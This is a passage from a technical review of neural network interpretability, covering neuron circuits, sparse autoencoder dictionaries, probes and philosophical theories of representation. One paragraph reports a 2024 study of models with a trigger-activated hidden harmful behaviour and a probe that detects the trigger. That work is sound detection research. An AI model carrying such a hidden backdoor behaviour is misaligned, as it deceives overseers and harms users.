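where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. A piece with g = 0 can take any strength from nothing to full, and the output should remain the same throughout. Training also penalises high values of g, so it looks for as many pieces as possible that the model can do without on each input.

This test is stricter than removing a piece once, because the output must stay the same when many different combinations of unimportant pieces are removed. The new version worked on somewhat larger toy models, but neither 2025 paper decomposes a language model. Both succeeded on networks whose correct decomposition the researchers largely knew in advance. Shi and colleagues now list parameter decomposition as one of four families of methods for recovering features, alongside probes, sparse dictionaries and methods that replace part of a network's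 computation.

Working with weights still depends partly on data, because "as few pieces as possible" means as few as possible on the inputs used for training. If two features always occur together in those inputs, one piece can serve both, even if the model could process them separately. The advantage over an activation dictionary is that the pieces must reproduce what the network does, so there is no benefit to drawing a distinction that doesn't affect the output.

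### Same picture, different networks

Even networks with identical outputs can work differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared networks that each draw a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the system altered the networks behind them to produce variations. Kumar and colleagues trained the others by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

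Because the only inputs are pixel positions, everything a hidden unit does can be shown as an image. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, many units showed recognisable parts or symmetries, and changing a single weight could alter the mouth in a sensible way. In the trained network, the units showed irregular fragments, and changing a weight tended to distort several parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the same regularity is spread over separate pieces, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other.

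If large models are like this, they may have no neat list of features, whichever axes or shapes researchers use to look for one. But a network that draws only one image can get every pixel right without learning that faces are symmetrical or that mouths can open. A model trained on millions of images or texts can fit them more efficiently by reusing what they have in common, and the experiment lacks this pressure. The evolved networks are also unusual because people selected them over many generations and may have favoured those whose variations looked sensible.

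## Whether neurons or learned sparse features are the network's own units

The neurons of an MLP have one clear advantage over other candidates for the network's own units, because they form a privileged basis. But the network may still not compute with single neurons, since training could spread each thing it uses over many of them. Sparse autoencoders offer another set of candidates, the elements of a learned dictionary. If either set is the network's own, researchers should find roughly the same units whatever settings they use, and those units should play a part in the network's computation, not merely reflect patterns in the text.

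### How neurons lost favour

Much of the early work on language networks examined neurons one at a time. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation and the length of a line. Researchers often collected the inputs that activated a neuron most and looked for something those inputs shared.

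In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others exposed a weakness in judging neurons by the images that activate them most. They chose random directions in the activation space of image networks and collected the images that scored highest along each one. These images looked as similar to each other as the images that most activated a single neuron. An image network gives similar images similar activations, so the highest-scoring images along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Such images alone therefore can't show that neurons are special compared with other directions.

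Network dissection, described earlier, showed that the neurons of some image networks are easier to interpret than random axes. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, and researchers increasingly looked for learned directions instead.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether people find such directions easier to interpret than single neurons. They took 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50, an image-recognition network. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and factorised the layer's activations on these images into ten non-negative directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. In each trial, a participant saw nine images with high scores on a neuron or direction, nine with low scores, and two new images. The participant had to pick the new image that belonged with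 the first nine, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Across three experiments with 560 participants and 15,720 responses, people did significantly better with the learned directions than with neurons, especially in the deepest layers. Removing a direction also lowered the network's score for its answer more than removing a neuron did. An earlier comparison of 162 features in a small language model had a similar result, but one of the researchers did all the scoring.

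The design favours the directions somewhat. Factorising 300 images tends to group images with similar activations, so it is likely to produce coherent sets. Colin and colleagues then chose one direction out of ten but took each neuron as it was. A direction can also combine activity from hundreds of neurons, so removing it should do more damage than removing a single neuron, whether or not the direction is a natural unit. The experiments are good evidence about which units people can interpret, but much weaker evidence about which units the network uses.

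### A circuit of 200 neurons

In language models, some of the evidence against neurons as the network's own units came from measuring in the wrong place. Studies that compared learned features with "neurons" often used the MLP's output, the vector that it adds to the residual stream. The neurons are one step earlier, before the matrix W₂ mixes them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single active neuron writes to all 4,096 coordinates of the output, so a researcher would need thousands of output coordinates to describe a task that depended on only one neuron.

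Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured the difference this makes. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The benchmark has four sentence templates, and each sentence is paired with one whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse. For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it.

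A circuit here is a small set of nodes, and each node is one unit at one token position. To test a circuit, one replaces the activations of all the other nodes with their averages over a data set and measures m, the model's score (logit) for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, R for all the nodes outside the circuit, and ∅ for the case where every node has its average value. Then

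faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because on its own it does as well as the full model. Its completeness, confusingly, is 0, because the other nodes alone do nothing useful. Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0.5, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the other nodes alone by 0.6. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.94, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.03.

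There are too many sets of nodes to test them all, so Arora and colleagues ranked the nodes by estimated importance and kept the top ones. They first used integrated gradients, which moves an activation in small steps from its value in the counterpart sentence to its actual value, averages the gradient of m over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change. With this ranking, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

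A better ranking method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. For each input, RelP treats the attention weights, the rescaling factors and part of the nonlinear function as constants, which makes the model nearly linear. It then multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient. Llama's neurons multiply two numbers together, so this calculation would count their output twice. If a neuron computes 2 × 3 = 6, for example, multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 6 + 6 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient. The simplified model is used only to choose the nodes, and the tests are run on the original model.

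With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and "The secretaries near the cars" takes up six token positions including the start marker. Counting each neuron once per position gives about 2.75 million nodes, of which the circuit is about 0.007%. Arora and colleagues got similar results without the counterpart sentences. They also got similar results in two Gemma 2 models, where neuron circuits were again far smaller than MLP-output circuits and competitive with autoencoder circuits. An autoencoder circuit could include whatever the dictionary failed to explain as an extra node, which made the comparison fairer to the autoencoders.

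### Why this doesn't mean one neuron per concept

The circuit's 200 neurons explain only how the model distinguishes a plural subject from a singular one. Averages over sentences of a similar form preserve much of what those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The model still relies on many other neurons to process each sentence.

Every circuit could also be small even if every neuron were polysemantic, because a circuit's size doesn't determine how many other circuits its neurons belong to. Suppose a model with 458,752 neurons performs 10,000 such tasks, and each task needs 200 neurons. The tasks would need two million neurons in total, counting repeats, so each neuron would be used in more than four tasks on average.

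Some of the neurons clearly have more than one role. Because of the multiplication, a Llama neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Neuron 12,056 in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". In a test with 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose contribution to the answer was higher for sums ending in 1 than for other sums 99.9% of the time. The automatic description of that neuron was about the word "and" before lists and gave no hint of its role in arithmetic.

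The second main example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier work at Anthropic had used learned features to trace how another model answered a similar question, and found steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In Llama, Arora and colleagues used RelP to find 257 neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer.

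One neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions in the set. However, this explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, and choosing neurons by their descriptions makes a neat explanation more likely. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections to interpret. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons for the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

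They also removed 12 neurons by hand from the Dallas circuit and others like it, because these neurons were active in every data set and at many token positions. Removing them is sensible if the aim is to find what is specific to a task, but a full account of the network's units would have to include them.

The results therefore support the neuron axes as a good starting point and undermine the claim that finding small circuits requires a learned dictionary. The evidence that neurons are better than other axes is weaker, because MLP outputs differ from MLP neurons in number as well as in axes. The cleanest comparison would be with a random rotation of the neurons.

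### Do autoencoders find units or make them?

A sparse autoencoder will produce a dictionary from any set of activations, whether or not the network has units of that kind. One way to test whether it does is to train two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights and compare their dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this in 2025 with the activations of an MLP in Llama 3 8B. With dictionaries of about 131,000 elements, only about 30% of the elements in one had a close match in the other. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest entries depended more on the starting weights than those trained with an L1 penalty.

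This seems to count against the view that dictionaries find existing units, but it isn't decisive. Suppose the network has more features than the dictionary can hold, and each run finds a random selection of them. Two runs would then share 30% of their elements if the network had about 440,000 features (131,000 divided by 0.3). If so, larger dictionaries should overlap more between runs. We have no reason to expect this if the elements are only convenient ways of dividing up the activations.

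As a dictionary grows, several narrower elements often replace one broad one, as with the base64 elements described earlier. This is called feature splitting, and it can make the dictionary lose a real feature. Suppose a network has three directions of length 1 at right angles, for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. A text about a dog has the activation "pet" + "dog". A dictionary with all three directions needs two active elements to represent it, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with one element halfway between "pet" and "dog", and another halfway between "pet" and "cat", needs only one active element, with a strength of 1.41. The sparsity penalty is lower for the second dictionary, so training favors it, even though it has no element for pets in general.

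In a related failure called absorption, the general element remains but does not respond to some of the inputs it should. David Chanin and others described it in 2024, using the first letters of words. An autoencoder might have an element that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate element for "short" has absorbed that part of the activation. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary was not enough to remove the problem.

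Dictionaries also leave part of each activation unexplained. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million elements on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The error is partly systematic. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2 activations with their reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random vectors equally far from the originals, so the error contains something that the model uses.

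Some elements, called dense latents, are not sparse and can be active on more than a tenth of all tokens. A 2025 study by Xiaoqing Sun and others suggests that they reflect something dense in the activations themselves, much like the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues set aside, rather than a flaw in training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, few dense latents appeared. A description in which everything is sparse therefore probably leaves out part of the network, whether its units are neurons or learned features.

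### Random networks and random dictionaries

A more serious challenge comes from controls using untrained networks, which should contain little or nothing to find. In 2025, Thomas Heap and others trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and on trained models from the Pythia family. They then had a language model describe each element of the autoencoders and measured how well the description predicted where the element was active. The scores were similar for the random and trained networks.

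This is possible because a random network still receives real text. Its activations depend on which words are present, each text contains only a few of all possible words, and an element that responds to one word is easy to describe. Elements from random networks did tend to be this simple, while those from trained networks were more abstract. A good description score is therefore no evidence that the network learned the feature, although the result doesn't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

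In 2026, Anton Korznikov and others trained autoencoders with either the directions of the dictionary elements or their activation patterns tied to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary ones on a test of interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that a dictionary can score well even when its directions barely move from their random start. Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and found that they explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

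Szegedy and others raised the same doubts about neurons in 2013. If random directions do almost as well on a test, passing it doesn't make a unit special. However, a direction that stays "near its random start" can learn more than that phrase suggests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a dictionary of this kind is far from random. The comparison is more informative when the directions stay fixed at their random starting values.

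### The atomic theory

The best reply to these doubts comes from a paper of October 2026 by Peng and colleagues. They argue that a network can have a fixed set of features, or atoms, even though autoencoders give different results in different settings. Their one postulate adds conditions to the equation f(x) = Az(x), the form of the linear representation hypothesis given earlier. The columns of A, here the atomic directions, each have length 1. The list z(x) has no negative values, and at most K of its M values are nonzero. The matrix A must also satisfy

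‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some positive constant γ and every list v with at most 2K nonzero values. This condition ensures that two different lists of K or fewer active atoms never produce the same activation, since their difference has at most 2K nonzero values.

From this they prove that the atoms are unique in a certain sense, provided that atoms occur in every combination of K with sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary that describes the activations exactly can use fewer elements per input. An exact dictionary with fewer elements in total must use at least 2K on some inputs. Any exact dictionary with M elements, at most K of them active on each input, must be the same dictionary, possibly in a different order.

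Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the two together would save effort. But to mention a tree on its own, the person would have to add a second word meaning "without a sidewalk", when "tree" would have been enough. Separate words become useful because the person also has to describe cases where the things occur apart.

Real concepts don't occur in every combination. Any text about dogs, for example, is also about animals. Peng and colleagues treat such nested features separately and find that their directions are no longer unique, because one can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and increase the parent's activation to compensate. The set of inputs on which each feature is active stays fixed. For most everyday concepts, then, the theory may determine when a feature is active but not its exact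 direction.

### The recovery principle

No real dictionary is large enough to hold all the atoms, so the uniqueness theorem can't be tested directly. A second theorem, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. If a dictionary with m elements has a suitable sparsity and an error close to the best possible, it recovers every atom for which

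pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller sum T(m), so it recovers a longer list of atoms, starting with the most common.

The guarantee is weak because, if the shares fall in proportion to 1/i², it covers a number of atoms proportional only to the square root of the dictionary's size. Leaving out the constant, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 elements and about 360 for one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues report that simulated autoencoders recover a much larger share of the atoms, so the theory so far predicts the direction of the results better than their size. They suspect that a stronger theorem is true.

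It makes three predictions. Many features of a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that occur often in both datasets. Large enough dictionaries should contain both parent and child features, so a parent that disappears through splitting should eventually reappear as dictionaries grow.

### Testing the three predictions

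Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They used 90 million texts and nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. They allowed 32 active elements in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest. They counted two elements as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

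In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6% of elements for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had matches in all five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues instead matched elements by how strongly their activations correlated, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

This is compatible with the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy percent of 4,096 elements is about 2,900, while 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000, so the larger dictionaries have many more stable elements. They also have many rarer elements that differ from run to run. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of model.

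To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 elements on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. The overlap of 26% to 59% mentioned earlier comes from comparing pairs of these collections. Principal components overlapped by at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Some of the pairs had texts in common, so the lower end of the range is the fairer test. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because when two of them explain nearly the same amount of variance, a small change in the data can rotate both.

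The third prediction is the most surprising, because splitting usually looks one-way. Peng and colleagues tested it on the first letters of words, places and biological species. Average recovery was highest at the two largest sizes for every level of these hierarchies. The table shows an example from the Gemini dictionaries. For each of four two-letter beginnings, it gives the share of cases that activated the element closest to "begins with a".

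| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate elements had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" cases, and each pointed partly in the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. Similarly, in the pet example, the best choice for a dictionary with room for two elements is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", while a larger dictionary can separate "pet", "dog" and "cat".

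However, the largest dictionaries also had four times as many active elements as the small ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the small dictionaries as many active elements as the largest, the dip disappeared. So splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active elements, as the pet example suggests, rather than from the dictionary's size. This supports their broader point that splitting is an artefact of the settings. It also means the return of lost parents is not separate evidence for the theory of dictionary size.

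### What would other theories have predicted?

A correct prediction supports a theory only if rival theories predict something different. One rival theory is that dictionary elements are like clusters of similar texts, which divide as the dictionary grows. If so, broad features should disappear for good. Peng and colleagues tested this using k-means, an ordinary clustering method. The k-means clusters became steadily smaller, but the larger autoencoders kept about as many broad features as the smaller ones, which is good evidence against the cluster theory.

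Another rival explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the stable features come from the texts and would appear in any reasonable representation of them. Suppose someone gives every word in the language a random direction and represents a short text by adding the directions of its words. Each text contains few words, word counts are never negative, and with enough dimensions random directions are very likely to meet the condition on A. This representation satisfies the postulate, with words as the atoms, even though none of it was learned. The recovery principle could then apply to it as well.

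| Theory | Broad features in larger dictionaries | Dictionaries from different data | The same tests on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms that the network learned | Persist | Share common features | Few stable features beyond those in the input |
| Clusters that divide | Disappear | Share some large clusters | Disappear |
| Sparse structure of the text | Persist | Share common features | Persist as before |

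The first and third rows differ only in the last column, an experiment whose outcome the published tests have not settled. The results that Heap and others found in random networks suggest that the third theory is worth taking seriously.

The matching rule may also count too many atoms as matches. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If four or more atoms are spaced evenly around a circle, every direction in its plane is within 45 degrees of one of them. Dictionaries that divide a curved feature at arbitrary points could therefore match quite well, even though the curve has no natural division into atoms. Matching by activation is a stricter test here, and it gave slightly lower figures.

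The choice of models limits the conclusion further. An embedding model's output is typically used to compare texts, often by a simple measure of similarity, and no later layer computes with its features. Stable features in such a vector show how the model represents texts, but not whether a language model computes with atoms. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. When they compared their two models, the largest dictionaries had about 11,000 features in common at a correlation of 0.7 (8% of each dictionary) and about 27,000 at 0.5 (21%). This overlap falls well short of one universal list of atoms, but is far more than one would expect if the features were arbitrary.

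### Evidence from images

Models that handle both images and text also challenge the theory's assumption that a concept has one direction. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on the image vectors and text vectors of four such models, then matched the elements that were active on the same captioned pictures. Even the best-matched elements usually pointed in different directions. For baseball, the image element and the text element had a cosine of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. An autoencoder trained on both kinds of vector may therefore use two elements for one concept, so a duplicate in the dictionary can reflect how the model itself arranges its vectors. This doesn't hold for every concept, since Peng and colleagues found colour features in the Gemini model that responded to images, ordinary text and numerical colour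 codes.

A test from September 2026 asked whether the usual quality measures can tell good dictionaries from bad ones. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained several types of autoencoder on the activations of three image models. They adapted the description test from language models as follows:

1. Cut each image into patches and have a captioning model describe every patch.
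2. Show a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate an element, with the activation for each patch, and ask what the element responds to.
3. Give a language model this explanation and the captions from ten more images, five with high activations and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the activation for each patch.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

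They checked this score in a study with human participants, then compared it with six standard measures, including reconstruction accuracy, the number of active elements, and how much the dictionary's directions overlap. The standard measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another.

Despite its title, the paper tests the tools of measurement rather than whether image models represent features as directions. The new score has limits too, because captions may leave out textures and shapes that are hard to describe, and the result depends on patch size. But the finding makes it hard to argue that a dictionary's features are the network's own units because the dictionary is sparse, accurate and nearly free of overlap. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that these properties may be necessary for a readable dictionary but are not guaranteed to be sufficient.

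### Experiments that would decide the matter

The most useful next step would be to repeat the three tests of the atomic theory on an untrained copy of each model, with the same texts and settings. If about 70% of the features in the small dictionaries persist there too, their stability comes from the text. If the figure is much lower, or if the persistent features only track single words, training has created units that can be recovered with different dictionaries. The same comparison in the residual stream of a language model would show whether the result extends to networks that use their features in later computation.

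A second experiment would train many dictionaries of each size from different random starts. The number of elements shared by all the runs should keep growing with dictionary size if autoencoders find an increasing part of a fixed list, and level off if they only divide up the activations. One could then intervene on elements that appear in every run and on elements that appear in only one, matched for how often and how strongly they are active. If the network uses the shared elements, intervening on them should have larger, or at least more specific, effects.

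Neurons and dictionaries also need to be compared directly on equal terms. Researchers could build circuits in the same MLP layers from the original neurons, randomly rotated neurons, a trained dictionary, and a dictionary whose directions are random and frozen. The comparison would need hundreds of tasks, and ordinary text as well as templates, because a unit with many functions can look simple when tested on only one task, such as subject-verb agreement. Researchers would fix each unit's description on some tasks and use it to predict the unit's effect on the others. If neurons do better than their rotated versions but no better than a dictionary, the architecture's axes matter but don't give the whole list of units. If the trained dictionary does no better than the frozen one, its elements are probably a convenient way to describe the activations and not parts of the network.

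## When a pattern counts as representing something

Suppose a researcher records a language model's activations on many sentences and finds a direction along which activation is high when the subject is plural and low when it is singular. The only exceptions are subjects such as "the news" and "mathematics", for which activation is high although the verb is singular. The direction might represent plural subjects and misrepresent these exceptions, or it might represent subjects that look plural, in which case it makes no errors. Both descriptions fit all the recorded data. More data won't settle the matter, because the researcher can treat each new exception either as an error or as part of what the direction represents.

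*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a well-known version of this problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light causes the same activation as a dog, it is unclear why the activation should represent dogs and not "dogs or badly lit horses". The problem also arises without such unusual cases, when several properties occur together. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Such a cell's response correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, and the correlations alone don't show which of the three it represents.

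Whether a pattern represents a property may depend on three conditions:

- **Information.** Knowing the pattern improves a guess about the property.
- **Use.** Later parts of the network use this information.
- **Possible error.** The pattern can be wrong about the property.

A pattern can meet one condition without meeting the others. Heart rate carries information about excitement, but few people would say it represents excitement. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many of its neurons carry information about the motion, but only some affect the judgement. When someone puts on glasses that reverse left and right, they reach to the wrong side for an object, although their visual system has as much information about its position as before. To call this a misrepresentation, we need a standard for what the visual state should indicate, and the amount of information doesn't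 provide one.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed similar criteria in 2023, including one for misrepresentation. She argued that if representation explains why a system succeeds, misrepresentation should explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not mention error. Such a test might still pick out the right states, but we would need something else to determine whether the direction is wrong about "news".

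Baker and colleagues distinguish representations as information, as usable information and as information that the system actually uses, and think each notion suits different research. Usable information is relevant to the system's goals or in a format that a simple decoder can read, and preferably both. The retina's output, for example, contains the information needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process it further before a linear decoder could identify the object.

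### What a probe can show

A probe tests for information. Researchers record activations h, label each one with the property of interest, and train a small classifier to predict the label:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

The matrix W and bias b are learned, and g turns the result into a prediction. A linear probe has this form, while an MLP probe adds one or more hidden layers.

A probe's high accuracy can mislead because the network may not use the information the probe detects. Suppose a layer has a unit that is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but all the weights from this unit to later layers are zero. A probe will be 100% accurate, yet replacing the unit's value with a random number would not affect the output. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing as a realistic case.

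The probe may also learn the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb. If the activation only identifies the word, the probe can memorise the label for each word, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags and used that label wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

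| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe was hardly better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising arbitrary labels. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the MLP probe did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with the real ones (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise such probes, didn't reliably make them more selective.

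Measuring selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may therefore be more accurate on the first layer because it makes the word easier to identify.

Control tasks also have problems. A probe can learn one only if the activations distinguish the words, although Hewitt and Liang claimed that only the probe itself can learn the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Low selectivity can therefore mean that a layer identifies words well rather than that the probe is too powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels ignore context, although many real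 words are ambiguous. The best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so selectivity compares two different kinds of task.

Researchers have also disagreed about what probe accuracy measures. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), they have taken it to show the quality of a representation, how readable the information is, or whether anyone can extract it at all. Barez and colleagues now recommend six standards:

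1. Report a control task.
2. Use the simplest probe that works.
3. Test whether the network uses the property by intervening.
4. Report results for all layers, not only the best one.
5. Keep claims about information separate from claims about use.
6. Repeat the experiment with other random seeds and divisions of the data.

One reason to prefer simple probes is a 2025 result by Denis Sutter and others, cited by Barez and colleagues, that a sufficiently complex map can match even an untrained network to a chosen causal account.

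Sometimes a researcher only needs evidence that activations contain certain information. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and others studied models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. They took the difference between average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, although they computed it without any examples of the trigger or the behaviour. Such a detector can be useful even if the direction plays no part in causing the behaviour.

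### Removing a property or swapping it

To test for use, researchers change the activation during a run. In amnesic probing, they train a linear probe with direction w and remove the part of the activation that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the component of h = (3, 1) along w = (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), for which the probe's output is zero. If the model then chooses verbs less accurately, the removed component was necessary for its usual performance. A new probe may still detect the property along other directions, so researchers often repeat the procedure.

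The other main method swaps activations between runs. A researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", saves the part of the activation that seems to encode the subject's grammatical number, and inserts it while the model processes "The key to the cabinet". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the inserted part is enough to change the verb in that context. A stricter test of sufficiency keeps only the proposed circuit intact and replaces all other activations, as in the tests of subject-verb agreement circuits described earlier.

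These tests can give different results when a network has backup pathways. Suppose a layer has two copies of the subject's grammatical number, each 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes only one copy.

| Later layers choose a plural verb if | Set one copy to 0 in a plural sentence | Set one copy to 1 in a singular sentence |
|---|---|---|
| either copy is 1 | Verb stays plural | Verb becomes plural |
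| both copies are 1 | Verb becomes singular | Verb stays singular |

In the first row, the copy is sufficient for a plural verb but not necessary, and in the second it is necessary but not sufficient. The later layers use both copies in both networks, so neither a failed removal nor a failed swap shows that a pattern is unused. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

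Unnatural activations can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a unit's activation r always lies between 4 and 6 on real text, and a later unit computes ReLU(3 − r). The later unit then always outputs 0, so variation in r doesn't affect it. If an experimenter sets r to 0, the later unit outputs 3 and the model's answer may change. This shows how the network reacts to a value of r that never occurs on real text, not what r does in normal use. Replacing r with its average, 5, would avoid the problem here. Swapping uses real values, but it can still combine them in ways that never occur, such as a plural marker in an activation that otherwise describes one key.

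Grammatical number has passed this kind of test in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, showed that manipulating a linear encoding of the subject's number predictably changed how accurately BERT conjugated verbs. The encoding starts at the subject's position and moves to the verb's position by the final layer. If the sentence has other clues to the number, such as a second verb that agrees with the subject, the encoding also spreads to other positions in the middle layers, so an experimenter who edits only one position could miss it.

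### Four theories applied to one direction

These experiments test whether a pattern carries information and whether the network uses it, but not whether the pattern misrepresents something. Suppose activation along a direction for grammatical number is high for "The keys" and low for "The key", but also high for "The key to the cabinets", where the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural. The activation could be misrepresenting the number of the subject or correctly representing the number of the nearest noun. To decide which, we need a theory of what makes a state about one thing and not another.

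According to causal or informational theories, a state represents what causes it or what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probes are a natural test for such theories. But in the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense, a state can carry the information that the subject is plural only if the subject is plural, which rules out misrepresentation. Weaker notions of information allow errors, but then it is again unclear whether the direction represents plural subjects or plural nouns nearby.

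Teleological theories, associated especially with Ruth Millikan and Dretske's later work, say that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Natural selection supplies that function in animals, and training could supply it in a network. If training kept the direction because it tracks the subject's number and so helps to predict the verb, its high value for "The key to the cabinets" is an error. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) stresses that these theories require the right kind of later use as well as the right history, so a direction that nothing later in the network uses has no content.

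However, it is hard to say exactly what training selected for. A language model learns to predict what people write, and people sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are". If the direction helps to predict this mistake, its function may be to indicate the verb the writer will choose, in which case its high value may be correct. On the classical versions of the theory, representation also depends on history, so the directions in a network that got the same weights by accident would represent nothing, even though the network would behave identically. Nicholas Shea's version relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements, partly to deal with such cases.

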